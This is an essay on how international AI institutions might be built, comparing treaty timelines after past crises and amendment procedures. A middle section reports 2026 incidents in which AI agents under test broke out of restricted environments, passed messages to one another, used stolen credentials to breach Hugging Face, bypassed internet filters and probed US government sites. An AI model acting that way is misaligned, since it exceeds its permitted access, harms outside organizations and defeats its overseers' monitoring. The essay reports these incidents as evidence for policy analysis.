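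Another difficulty is whether to include China in the forum. In May, OpenAI supported an American-led body with China as a member, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026). A month later, at the G7 summit, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind proposed a coalition that would exclude China, which PYMNTS compared to a NATO for AI. The summit produced no binding result.

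The Baruch Plan, an American proposal after the Second World War to put all dangerous nuclear activities under the control of an international organization, failed for a similar reason. Boudreaux and colleagues, whom Hatz cites, say the Soviet Union rejected it because it seemed designed to preserve the American lead. They think the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop more countries from getting the bomb. China might see Altman's forum the way the Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan, particularly if Washington decided who could use the best models. Supporters of a more neutral body can fairly claim that China would find it easier to join, but they haven't yet shown that the United States would join too.

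## How long crises take to produce stronger institutions

Any plan that relies on a future crisis depends on how quickly governments can respond to it with working rules. They have to recognize that the existing rules are inadequate, adopt a new text, bring it into force and put it into practice. Each stage can take weeks or years, and governments that complete the early stages quickly may still take a long time over the later ones.

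### Delays after six crises

The table gives the delays for eight texts that followed six crises. Recognition runs from the day the danger became public to the first official call or decision to negotiate the new rule. The last stage runs from entry into force to the first time the rule's main mechanism operated, for example at a review meeting. The numbers in brackets are months since the previous stage.

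| Crisis and resulting text | Problem recognized | Text adopted | In force | In practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Titanic*, 15 April 1912: convention on safety at sea | 30 July 1912 (3) | 20 January 1914 (18) | Never | None |
| Chernobyl, 26 April 1986: notification convention | 21 May 1986 (1) | 26 September 1986 (4) | 27 October 1986 (1) | January 1989, reporting manual (27) |
| Chernobyl, 26 April 1986: Convention on Nuclear Safety | September 1991 (65) | 17 June 1994 (33) | 24 October 1996 (28) | April 1999, first review meeting (30) |
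| Iraq's secret nuclear programme, July 1991: IAEA Additional Protocol | June 1996 (59) | 15 May 1997 (11) | 12 December 1997, in Australia (7) | January 2001, new inspection system in Australia (37) |
| SARS, 12 March 2003: revised health regulations | 28 May 2003 (3) | 23 May 2005 (24) | 15 June 2007 (25) | April 2009, first emergency declared (22) |
| Attacks of 11 September 2001: ship and port security code | November 2001 (2) | 12 December 2002 (13) | 1 July 2004 (19) | 1 July 2004 (0) |
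| COVID-19, 30 January 2020: amended health regulations | May 2022 (28) | 1 June 2024 (24) | 19 September 2025 (16) | Too early to say |
| COVID-19, 30 January 2020: Pandemic Agreement | 1 December 2021 (22) | 20 May 2025 (42) | Not yet | None |
| **Range in months** | 1–65 | 4–42 | 1–28 | 0–37 |
| **Median in months** | 12.5 | 21 | 17.5 | 27 |

Two of the texts have no date of entry into force. The First World War kept the 1914 convention from taking effect, and its replacement took effect only in 1933. The Pandemic Agreement opens for signature only after governments adopt an annex on sharing samples of dangerous germs and the benefits of research on them, and it then needs 60 ratifications to take effect. If both texts are counted as slower than all the others, the median time to entry into force rises from 17.5 months to 22.

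Together, the stages take a long time. Only four of the eight texts were in force within six years of the crisis, and only the notification convention took less than two years.

Recognition time varies most. It was three months or less in four cases and between 22 and 65 months in the other four, so no case is close to the median. Long delays can occur even when officials see the problem. The IAEA knew in 1991 that its inspections had missed Iraq's programme, but it spent much of the next five years working out what it could do with its existing authority. A long emergency can also occupy the officials who would have to write the new rules. COVID-19 kept health ministries busy for nearly two years before they agreed to negotiate a treaty about the next pandemic.

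Agreements can also enter into force years before they are widely or fully applied. The Additional Protocol took effect in its first country within seven months, but nearly seven years passed before it applied in the European Union. The revised health regulations of 2005 gave governments until 2012 to build basic systems for detecting outbreaks, and when the deadline came, more than 100 of them asked for extra time. The World Health Organization had been working on that revision since 1995, before SARS.

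The *Titanic* case is some evidence against the need for an early body. No international shipping organization existed in 1912, yet governments finished the text of a convention 21 months after the sinking, sooner than in five of the other seven cases. But when World War I broke out, no organization was responsible for the convention, and governments did not adopt another until 1929.

### Why some responses were faster

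Judging from past disasters, an international agreement is more likely when there is already an institution that has technical staff and that rival governments trust, the cause of the disaster is clear, the harm crosses borders, the most important governments have compatible interests, and somebody has a workable remedy ready. Most of these conditions resemble those that Wilkinson and colleagues drew from the 2008 financial crisis, although they say less about having a remedy ready.

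Two nuclear accidents illustrate the difference. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The accident released very little radiation, but about 140,000 people temporarily left their homes. The American regulator tightened its rules on operator training and emergency planning, and in December the companies that ran nuclear plants founded an institute to inspect one another's work. Foreign governments sent observers and asked for reports, and from 1982 the IAEA offered safety reviews to countries that invited them. No treaty followed, because the accident had exposed faults that the United States could correct at home.

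Workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected radiation from Chernobyl two days after the explosion, before the Soviet Union had acknowledged the accident, and the source was easy to establish. No treaty had obliged the Soviet Union to warn its neighbours, so the missing rule was obvious. Because the Soviet Union and the Western countries all belonged to the IAEA, nobody had to argue about who would host talks on a new rule, and the agency's staff already had guidelines to draw on.

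The conditions also fit some other accidents. The 2011 Fukushima accident received the same severity rating as Chernobyl, and the IAEA was larger and more experienced by then. But most of the damage on land was in Japan, and governments adopted only a non-binding action plan.

The attacks of September 2001 fit this pattern less well. They took place in one country, yet the code on ship and port security was the second-fastest text in the table to take effect. The United States wanted the code and could turn away ships that had called at insecure ports. Its own port security law set the same starting date, July 2004. Harm to a single country may therefore be enough if that country controls something the others need. An AI disaster inside the United States might have the same effect, because other countries want American chips and models, but only if the US government wanted international rules.

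The best comparison is between the two Chernobyl rows. The accident, the institution and the cross-border harm were the same in both, but the notification convention was in force after six months and the Convention on Nuclear Safety after ten and a half years. The first required governments to report accidents. The second covered how they regulated their own reactors and required them to answer questions from other members, though it contained no penalties. The Cold War may explain part of the delay, since many Western governments learned how unsafe some Soviet-designed reactors were only after it ended. Still, the comparison suggests that how much a treaty requires of governments can matter more than how badly the disaster frightened them. After an AI disaster, a duty to report incidents could plausibly follow within a year, while a power to inspect data centres might take several times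 as long.

The five conditions come from a handful of cases whose outcomes were already known, so they should not be treated as a formula. Compatible interests, for example, are much easier to recognize once governments have signed an agreement. An existing institution was present in every case in the table except the *Titanic*, including all the slowest, so it cannot explain why some of those cases moved faster than others.

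### The crises that are missing

The table includes only famous crises that led to a new binding agreement. It omits Three Mile Island, Fukushima and the 2014 West African Ebola epidemic because none of them did. The table therefore makes crises look more likely to produce agreements than they are.

A rough calculation suggests how large the bias is. Across the eight texts, the median time from crisis to entry into force is about six years, counting the two not in force as the slowest. Adding the three missing crises, also with no end date, raises the median to ten and a half years. The true figure could be higher still, because nobody has a full list of the crises that should be included. For someone planning to use the next AI disaster, the chance that it will lead to any binding text matters more than the median delay, but that chance can't be calculated from the table.

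### The Hugging Face incident

The AI incidents of 2026 let observers follow the first stages of a response as they happen. OpenAI itself called the most serious incident a "warning shot".

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was testing how well several models could exploit weaknesses in software. The test ran with fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public products have, and the models were not allowed to use the internet. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Agents that were stuck, mostly on these 198 tasks, got onto the internet, left messages for one another on an internal server and searched for the answers elsewhere. From 10 July they used stolen credentials and unknown software flaws to break into Hugging Face, where they obtained some private data. Most of them already had the correct answers,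 and the break-in did not improve their scores.

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July but did not know whose model was behind it. Its staff reconstructed more than 17,000 actions by the agents, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI's security alert came on 19 July. The company connected it to the intrusion the next day and disclosed this publicly on 21 July.

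The earliest signs dated from late May, when an OpenAI team saw an agent using the improvised message board and reaching the internet. The managers who dealt with a related breakdown in early July did not understand how significant this was. The entire delay between the first observation and the alert, about eight weeks, occurred inside one company. An international office that collected incident reports would have helped only if companies had to report near misses during internal tests and their staff recognized them as such.

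The explanation also changed during the investigation. On 21 July, OpenAI attributed the break-in to a combination of models that included GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had already released. Five weeks later, it said an internal research model had been mainly responsible. METR and Redwood Research, two outside groups that study AI risks, published their own investigation the same day. This was quick compared with past disasters such as Chernobyl, for which the Soviet Union took four months to give a full account. But the speed depended on OpenAI keeping good records and choosing to publish them.

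### The pause in September

OpenAI's second serious incident came on 20 September, during a training run. An agent was supposed to search a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the company's filters and reached a public chatbot on the live internet, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models after agent bypasses internet* (2026). OpenAI stopped the run, then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with any use of them that involved tools. In its safety case, the argument for why the training was safe, OpenAI had assumed that a model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded.

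This incident is separate from a set that OpenAI disclosed on 25 September, in which agents searching US government websites over the summer had gone beyond their instructions. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that some agents found developer keys for Education Department data, while others copied public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere. Transluce, an outside evaluator, said that agents apparently from OpenAI had also tried and failed to hack an Education Department website, but OpenAI did not confirm this. The article's headline links the pause to the government websites, but OpenAI said it paused training because of the agent that reached the chatbot.

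OpenAI ended the pause on 1 October. It had spent much of the summer tightening its controls, so the second escape suggests that even a prompt and expensive response may leave gaps.

### How companies responded

Companies acted within weeks of the July break-in. OpenAI locked away the research model and stopped some training for two weeks. When it described these steps in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, its largest planned training run was still on hold. Under a new rule for the most severe alerts, its security staff are expected to stop whatever the model is doing if they cannot show within 30 minutes that an alert is false.

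In early August, Meta too disclosed that one of its models had hacked another organization's system, during a test that an outside testing company had set up incorrectly. Anthropic also reported incidents, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office.

Yudkowsky and Soares had warned that companies might respond to a disaster by calling for more AI, and this partly happened. In its first statement, OpenAI argued that defenders need highly capable models to find weaknesses before attackers do, and the head of Hugging Face called for every defender to have broad access to AI. However, OpenAI also slowed its own work, and Condon reports that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic both called for a slowdown. Because the incident supported arguments for both more AI and a slowdown, it was less likely to push governments firmly in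 one direction.

### How governments responded

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, the American representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, citing the break-in as an example. The bill would require large developers to be able to slow down, suspend or shut off their most powerful models if the Secretary of Homeland Security ordered it. The sponsors could move so quickly because they already had a draft. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an account from the education company DeepLearning.AI, notes that the draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face first announced the break-in.

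The same bill shows the drawback of a text written earlier. Developers would have to report only a short list of serious events, such as ten or more deaths or a loss of control, and only if they happened outside structured testing. The Hugging Face break-in began in a structured test, so the bill might not require developers to report the incident its sponsors cited.

China and the United States took the main international step on 26 September, ten weeks after Hugging Face's announcement, when they announced a dialogue and incident channel. The incidents may have helped, but the timing does not prove it. The leaders were meeting anyway, and also discussed military communications and trade on the same visit (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*).

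The agreement left the difficult details for later. In November The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that the two sides planned to use the dialogue to share testing methods. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that, as of 17 November, nobody had said publicly who would staff the channel, how serious an incident had to be to trigger an alert, or what a government should do after receiving one. China called the talks an AI dialogue, while the White House called them a "Super Intelligence" dialogue. Without agreed thresholds, officials could mistake an accident for an attack, or decide that their own accident was too small to mention, as the Swiss and Dutch experts feared in 1986.

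President Trump did not treat the incidents as a reason to limit AI. After the September summit, he told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was ahead of China. At a meeting of Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November, he opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi Jinping urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

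By the table's measure, the response to the Hugging Face incident is still at the first stage. In early December, four and a half months after OpenAI's announcement, governments had made speeches, signed a declaration and agreed to talk, but had not decided to negotiate a binding text. At the same point after Chernobyl, experts had finished both conventions, and governments were about two weeks from adopting them. But in half of the table's cases, recognition took nearly two years or more, so four and a half months is not unusually long.

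The Hugging Face incident looks much more like Three Mile Island than Chernobyl. The cause became clear quickly, but the known damage was modest and fell mainly on one company. The United States could correct the faults at home, and no international body was responsible for receiving a report. A few other incidents crossed borders. In June an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for health insurance statistics, although OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records. A government in Australia's position has a direct interest in a rule requiring companies or their home governments to tell it promptly about such incidents.

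The incidents also came in a series, between May and September, and none was large enough to bring leaders to an emergency meeting. A series gives experts more evidence than one accident would, but it can also get the public used to escapes from tests. People may then not ask for new rules until something much worse happens.

Even a small accident can lead to a useful institution. After Three Mile Island, American plant operators spent years inspecting one another through their new institute. Chernobyl then led operators in other countries to do the same, and in 1989 they founded a worldwide association on the American model. The standards body that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were considering in September could become a similar starting point if the companies set it up and share its findings with outsiders.

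## Whether a body's powers can grow without fresh ratification

Ratification caused much of the delay after past crises. Founders of an AI body could avoid some of it by letting members vote to change certain rules, or by treating a government's silence as consent. Several treaties already work this way.

### Four procedures that avoid ratification

Article 2(9) of the *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) allows members to tighten the limits on a chemical that the treaty already covers by adopting an adjustment. The secretariat must send the proposal to all members at least six months before the meeting that will consider it. Members first try to reach consensus. If they can't, a two-thirds majority of those voting is enough, provided it includes a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others. The adjustment normally takes effect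 six months after members receive formal notice of it. It binds even those that voted against it, and a government that objects can avoid it only by leaving the protocol.

Adjustments have greatly strengthened the original commitment. In 1987 governments agreed that by 1999 they would halve their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the main chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Adjustments in 1990 and 1992 committed richer countries to end almost all use by 1996. Adjustments also take effect fairly quickly. A set adopted on 7 December 1995 was due to take effect on 5 August 1996, according to the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996).

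Under tacit acceptance, by contrast, a government that does nothing is counted as accepting the amendment. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, devised this procedure after earlier amendments repeatedly failed to take effect. IMO's *Conventions* reports that governments adopted six sets of amendments to the 1960 Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea between 1966 and 1973, none of which gained enough acceptances to take effect.

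Article VIII of the 1974 version of the convention, which appears in i-law's *2004 Amendments to the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea* (2004), sets out these steps for most technical rules:

1. IMO circulates the proposal at least six months before its safety committee considers it.
2. Two-thirds of the treaty's members present and voting approve it, with at least a third of all members in the room.
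3. Governments have two years to object, or as little as one year if the committee shortens the period.
4. The amendment fails if more than a third of members object, or if the objectors' merchant fleets make up at least half of the world's tonnage.
5. Otherwise it takes effect six months later for every member that has not objected. A member that needs more time can exempt itself for up to a year.

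The shortest possible time from adoption to effect is therefore 18 months, and IMO gives 18 to 24 months as the usual range. The ship and port security code that followed the attacks of September 2001 went through this process and took effect 19 months after adoption.

The World Health Organization lets members opt out of new regulations instead of requiring each member to ratify them. Under Article 21 of the *Constitution of the World Health Organization* (1946), its assembly can adopt binding regulations by simple majority on five subjects, including the international spread of disease, diagnostic standards and the safety of medicines. Under Article 22, a regulation binds every member except those that reject it by a deadline, and members can also enter reservations. A WHO convention, by contrast, needs a two-thirds vote and binds only the members that accept it.

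WHO's members amended the health regulations in 2022. Governments had 18 months to refuse the amendments, which took effect after 24 months, on 31 May 2024, according to the notice reproduced by the Government of Canada (2024). Four states refused and are not bound by them, according to a circular from WHO (2024). One of the amendments cut the waiting time for later changes from 24 months to 12.

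*Article XV Amendments* sets out a slow and a fast procedure for changing the Chemical Weapons Convention. A full amendment requires a special conference, a majority vote of all members with none against, and ratification by every state that voted for it. Members can change the lists of chemicals and most other technical rules more easily. The head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has 60 days to evaluate a proposal, and the Executive Council, a smaller group of member governments, has 90 days to make a recommendation. If no member objects within another 90 days, the recommendation stands. A single objection sends the proposal to the next conference of all members, where a two-thirds majority can decide if consensus fails. An approved change normally binds all members 180 days after they receive notice.

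### Adding Novichok agents to the chemical weapons lists

On 4 March 2018, attackers in Salisbury, England, poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter with a Novichok, one of a group of nerve agents that Soviet scientists had developed. The Chemical Weapons Convention already prohibited this, because it bans the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon. But Novichoks were not on Schedule 1, its list of the most dangerous agents, so the routine duties to declare laboratories and admit inspectors did not apply to them as they did to listed agents. Members had not changed the list since the convention entered into force in 1997.

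OPCW's scientific advisers had looked into reports of the agents in 2011 but could not confirm them, according to Alexander Kelle, a former OPCW policy officer. Kelle (2022), in *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals*, gives most of the following dates:

- **April 2018:** Guatemala raised the possibility of changing the list, and Russia asked the head of OPCW to draft a change. Governments did not fully appreciate that a member state had to make the formal proposal.
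- **16 October 2018:** The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of chemicals.
- **14 December 2018:** The head of OPCW issued an evaluation, just within the 60-day limit.
- **14 January 2019:** The Executive Council recommended the proposal on the last permitted day. Russia dissociated itself from the decision but did not oppose it.
- **25 February 2019:** The council voted to reject a rival Russian package of five changes, largely because one of them did not meet the criteria for Schedule 1.
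- **9 April 2019:** Russia objected to the approval of the first proposal, and Burundi objected to the rejection of the second.
- **27 November 2019:** The conference of all members adopted the first proposal and a modified Russian one together, by consensus.
- **7 June 2020:** The changes took effect for all members, 180 days after OPCW sent out formal notice on 10 December.

The process took 27 months from the attack, including more than seven before anyone made a formal proposal. Without the objections of April 2019, the first change could have taken effect in about October of that year, eight months sooner. Russia's foreign ministry called the proposal scientifically substandard and one of its chemicals "theoretical", according to Arms Control Today's *Russia Challenges Changes to CWC* (2019). Russia changed its position after the other members accepted Russia's alternative proposal,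 according to Arms Control Today's *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals*. Russia could delay the change under the fast procedure but would have needed many allies to stop it, whereas its vote alone could have blocked the change under the procedure for full amendments.

The change extended existing duties to more chemicals. According to OPCW's *Guidance for States Parties on Article VI Declaration Obligations and Inspections* (2020), a government with an undeclared laboratory already working on the newly listed agents had to declare it by 2 October 2020 if the work was to continue the following year. OPCW could then inspect the laboratory under the existing rules, with no new rights for its inspectors.

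The list was also soon out of date. In August 2020, two months after the change took effect, attackers poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. Kelle notes that the chemical they used combined features of several newly listed agents but was not on any of the lists.

### What the fast procedures leave out

Adjustments under the Montreal Protocol apply only to chemicals that the treaty already controls. Under Article 2(10), adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which governments must ratify. The United Nations notice of decisions from a September 1997 meeting records both procedures. Members adopted several adjustments, which took effect in mid-1998, and an amendment requiring governments to license trade in the controlled chemicals. The amendment took effect only in November 1999, and only for the states that had ratified it.

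Hydrofluorocarbons needed an amendment too, because they were new to the protocol. The Kigali Amendment of 2016 took effect in January 2019, but China joined only in 2021 and the United States only in 2022. Now that the chemicals are in the treaty, members can tighten the limits on them by adjustment. Governments therefore need to ratify only once to add a new subject, and can then strengthen the rules on it many times.

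The negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Safety of Life at Sea Convention let technical standards change quickly but made the rules on who may check compliance harder to change. The Chemical Weapons Convention's fast procedure for changes excludes the rules on challenge inspections, in which one member demands a short-notice visit to a site in another. In the Safety of Life at Sea Convention, tacit acceptance excludes the chapter on ship surveys and certificates, where two-thirds of members must expressly accept any change before it takes effect.

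An organization's basic structure is even harder to change. On 1 October 1999, IAEA members approved an amendment to enlarge the agency's board from 35 seats to 43. According to IAEA's *Amendement de l'article VI du Statut* (2025), the amendment had still not entered into force in July 2025 and needed acceptance by two-thirds of all members, which by then meant 120 states. Governments were still ratifying it more than 26 years after its approval, with Niger doing so in December 2025 and Senegal in April 2026, according to the Dutch government's treaty records in Treaty Database's *Amendment to article VI, paragraph A, of the Statute*. WHO took more than seven years, from May 1998 to September 2005, to add two seats to its own board, according to the dates in the United Nations' *Amendments to articles 24 and 25 of the Constitution*.

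Fast procedures don't usually create new powers, but there are exceptions. In 1995 governments used tacit acceptance to amend the convention on seafarers' training, giving IMO the authority to vet how members train and certify crews. Governments must submit information, and an IMO committee judges whether they meet the requirements. WHO's members used the opt-out procedure to adopt the revised health regulations of 2005, which let the organization's head declare an international emergency even if the affected country disagrees.

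In both cases the organization gained the power to collect information and reach a public judgement. Its staff still could not enter a site without permission or order anyone to stop an activity. Without fresh ratification, an AI body might likewise gain a right to review national testing institutes, but these precedents offer little support for adding inspections or compulsory pauses in the same way.

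### Enabling clauses and implied powers

Founders can also prepare for growth with an enabling clause, a treaty provision that lets a body take on new tasks or make new rules without a new treaty. For example, Article 21 of WHO's constitution covers quarantine and "other procedures designed to prevent the international spread of disease". This wording was broad enough for members to replace regulations that covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever with rules on all kinds of health emergencies.

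A clause in Article III of the IAEA's Statute may be more useful for AI. It lets the agency apply safeguards to an agreement between states if those states ask it to. When the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970, the IAEA could therefore check compliance without amending its own Statute. States still had to ratify the new treaty and conclude safeguards agreements, but the clause spared them from founding a second inspectorate. If an AI body had a similar clause and the United States and China later agreed to limit training, they could ask the body to verify their agreement without waiting for its other members to ratify anything.

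A broader clause usually comes with a stricter voting rule. Article 235 of the 1957 treaty founding the European Economic Community let member governments act towards the Community's goals where the treaty gave the Community no specific power, but only if they agreed unanimously. They used the article to pass environmental laws years before the treaty mentioned the environment. A similar clause would let an AI body do almost anything in a crisis that frightened every member, but any one government could block action beyond the body's listed powers.

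Even without an enabling clause, an organization may have implied powers, which its treaty does not mention but which it needs to do its work. The International Court of Justice established this in its 1949 opinion *Reparation for Injuries*. In September 1948, members of an extremist group in Jerusalem had murdered Count Folke Bernadotte, the UN's mediator in Palestine. The General Assembly asked whether the UN could claim compensation from a responsible government. The UN Charter did not provide for such a claim, but the court held that the UN could bring one because it must have the powers "essential to the performance of its duties". UN staff do dangerous work in many countries, and they could not do it independently if they had to rely on their own governments for protection.

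WHO reached the limit of this reasoning in 1996. Its assembly had asked the court whether a state that used nuclear weapons in war would break international law, given the effects on health and the environment. The court declined to answer, by 11 votes to 3. It accepted that WHO could study the health effects of nuclear weapons and prepare to treat victims. But those tasks are the same whether or not using the weapons is legal, so WHO did not need an answer to do its job. The court added that other parts of the UN were responsible for arms control and the use of force. On the same day, it answered a similar question from the General Assembly.

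Together, the two opinions give a rough test of which powers an AI body could claim without fresh ratification. A body whose founding treaty tells it to collect incident reports could probably set up a secure database, hire investigators and sign confidentiality agreements with companies, since it could hardly do the job otherwise. It could not infer a right to enter a laboratory against a government's wishes. It would also have trouble claiming a role in military AI if its founders had limited it to civilian uses, however serious a military accident was.

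### How the IAEA extended its inspections after Iraq

After inspectors discovered Iraq's secret nuclear programme in 1991, the IAEA had to decide which improvements to its inspections needed governments' fresh consent. Iraq had done some of the work in undeclared buildings at a nuclear site that inspectors visited regularly. They had missed it because in practice they checked only the material and places Iraq had declared.

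The IAEA's board began by rereading the existing safeguards agreements. The standard agreement gives the agency the right and the duty to ensure that safeguards cover all nuclear material in a country's peaceful activities, including material the government has hidden. In February 1992 the board confirmed that the agency could therefore demand special inspections beyond the usual locations. It also decided that governments should submit a new plant's design when they decide to build it. Previously, they could wait until about six months before nuclear material arrived.

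In 1993 the agency started a wider review, Programme 93+2, and sorted the resulting proposals into two parts. The first contained measures that it could take under its existing authority, and the board let it go ahead with them in 1995:

- Inspectors could wipe surfaces for traces of uranium and plutonium in places they already had the right to enter.
- They could make some routine inspections without notice.
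- The agency could ask for more information about closed plants and past operations.
- Its analysts could compare what governments declared with satellite images and published research.

The second part needed new authority. States would report on uranium mines, the manufacture of centrifuge parts and research that used no nuclear material. Inspectors would gain access to every building on a nuclear site and to some places elsewhere. These measures became the Additional Protocol of 1997, which Brazil and Egypt still had not accepted by 2025.

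This is probably the best precedent for a modest AI body, because the IAEA improved its inspections while governments negotiated over the rest. But it could do this only because inspectors already had access to the plants. An AI body with no access to data centres would have nowhere to use a better technique. If its founders accepted even a narrow right of access, such as to count the chips in a few declared buildings, its staff could later bring in better instruments without a new treaty.

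Events after the Iraq case also show why formal authority may not be enough. In February 1993 the IAEA asked to inspect two undeclared sites in North Korea, using the power its board had confirmed a year earlier. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The board referred the matter to the UN Security Council, but the inspectors did not get in.

### Which AI rules could go in an annex

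A founding treaty for an AI body could contain the main duties and leave changeable details to annexes. The table shows where each item might go.

| Item | Place | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Computation above which developers must report a training run | Annex | The number soon goes out of date, while the duty to report stays the same |
| Test methods | Annex | Specialists will have to revise them often |
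| Contents and deadlines of incident reports | Annex | Members have already accepted the duty to report |
| New kinds of reportable incident | Annex, if the treaty defines "incident" broadly | Otherwise each new kind could need an amendment |
| Checking compliance with later agreements | Enabling clause in the founding treaty | The states concerned can give their consent when they make the agreement |
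| Inspection of data centres | Founding treaty or a ratified protocol | It gives outsiders access to a country's territory and secrets |
| Power to halt training | Founding treaty or a ratified protocol | It overrides decisions that governments now make themselves |

The effect of changing a computing threshold depends on what the threshold triggers. If members lowered a reporting threshold from 10²⁶ calculations to 10²⁴, more companies would have the minor burden of filing reports. If training above the threshold were illegal, the same change would stop most frontier development. Founders could therefore let members adjust a reporting threshold by vote but require ratification for any change that turned it into a ban. They could also limit changes, perhaps to a factor of ten a year, so that governments would know in advance how far a vote could go.

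Thresholds also need a general rule behind them. Navalny's attackers used a chemical that was not on the Chemical Weapons Convention's lists, but this was still illegal because the convention bans the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon. A developer might similarly train a dangerous model with less computation than the annex specifies. If the founding treaty also required reports on any model that could, for example, copy itself to other computers without permission, the developer would have to report such a model even if it fell below the threshold.

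Even the fast procedures may be too slow for AI. At the pace the UN's scientific panel estimates, agents' capacity for software tasks would grow roughly 6-fold or more in the 18 months that tacit acceptance takes at its fastest. An annex on test methods would need much shorter deadlines, perhaps 60 days to object and 30 more before the change took effect. Shipping needs long notice partly because owners have to refit their ships, whereas a testing institute can change its software in weeks. Governments that needed new legislation would struggle to meet such deadlines. The Government of Canada's *Amendments to the Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling* (2021) gives 5 February 2021 as the date when the Novichok changes took effect for Canada, eight months after the OPCW's date.

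Copying another treaty's thresholds could also give a single country a veto. Under the shipping convention, countries with half of the world's tonnage can block an amendment. If founders replaced tonnage with AI computing power, the United States could do so alone, since it has most of the capacity in the largest AI supercomputers.

### Whether governments would join such a treaty

The obvious objection is that governments avoid treaties that others can change without their consent. In July 2025, for example, the United States rejected the latest amendments to WHO's health regulations on grounds of sovereignty, although it was already leaving the organization. American courts have also been wary. In 2006 a federal appeals court refused to enforce a decision by the Montreal Protocol's members on exemptions for a pesticide. The decision was not a formal adjustment to the treaty, but the judges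 doubted that Congress could have meant to let an international meeting make American law.

However, almost every government has joined treaties with these procedures. The Montreal Protocol has 198 parties, and the Chemical Weapons Convention has 193. Governments evidently tolerate some loss of control when the subject is narrow and they know the limits in advance. They may even gain from it. Villalobos and Maas cite the legal scholar Timothy Meyer, who argues that permanent decision-making bodies assure states of a place in later negotiations, because other members can't as easily choose new partners for each issue. A small country that joined an AI body early would have a vote on later testing standards, which the leading countries might otherwise negotiate among themselves.

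The high membership is only partly reassuring, because the negotiators kept the most intrusive powers out of the fast procedures, and governments might not have joined if those powers had been included. Most governments also had much less at stake in CFCs than the United States and China have in frontier AI.

The answer may be to let members opt out of some rules but not others. If one country opted out of a shared test method, the others could still use it and compare their results. An opt-out from a limit on training would be far more damaging, because a company in the country that opted out could build what the others had agreed not to. Founders would do better to require explicit agreement from every country with frontier developers before such a limit took effect, and then allow no exceptions.

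## Whether scheduled review conferences strengthen treaties

An AI body would probably need its members' fresh consent to gain stronger powers, such as inspections or compulsory pauses, and its founders could write a date for discussing those powers into the treaty. Many treaties provide for a review conference, usually every five years, at which members assess how the treaty is working and may strengthen it. A few of these conferences have settled questions that governments had avoided for decades. Others have produced only recommendations, or nothing.

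### What a review conference can do

At most review conferences, governments try to agree on a final document of recommendations. They may feel political pressure to follow the recommendations but have no legal duty to do so.

A conference can also agree on what the treaty means. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, anyone interpreting a treaty must take account of later agreements among its members about its meaning. The articles of the Biological Weapons Convention, for example, ban making and keeping biological weapons but do not expressly ban using them. In 1996 a review conference declared that the convention effectively prohibits their use. Members of an AI body might agree that a duty to report "incidents" covers an AI system's escape during a company's internal tests.

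Some conferences can adopt amendments. If members of the International Criminal Court fail to reach consensus on an amendment, two-thirds of them can adopt it, according to the United Nations' *Depositary Notification* (2010). Governments must still ratify it.

Finally, founders can leave part of a treaty for a later conference to complete, or give the treaty an expiry date and let a later conference extend it.

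### The treaty that was due to expire

The Non-Proliferation Treaty's initial 25-year term was due to end in 1995. Article X(2) required members to hold a conference then and decide, by majority vote, whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. Nobody knew for certain what the treaty's legal status would be if they failed to reach a decision.

By the third week of the 1995 conference, Canada had signed up at least 90 governments to support indefinite extension, according to the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group. That was a majority of the 178 members, but delegates could not agree on how to hold a vote. The conference president, the Sri Lankan diplomat Jayantha Dhanapala, therefore asked them to agree only that a majority existed. Governments that disliked indefinite extension could accept this as a statement of fact, so the conference did not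 need to vote.

In return, they also got a stronger review process and a set of disarmament principles, which Indonesia and South Africa had linked to the extension, according to the Arms Control Association's *The NPT in 1995*. The principles called for a nuclear test ban treaty by 1996. Governments finished the treaty that year, but it has never entered into force.

At the same conference, delegates tried and failed to reach consensus on how well members had carried out the treaty. Unlike the decision to extend the treaty, this review had no deadline and no majority rule. The comparison isn't perfect, because extending existing duties is easier than agreeing on who has broken them.

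### The crime that the founders left undefined

The treaty that founded the International Criminal Court in 1998 listed the crime of aggression, but governments could not agree on a definition. The court could not try anyone for the crime until they did.

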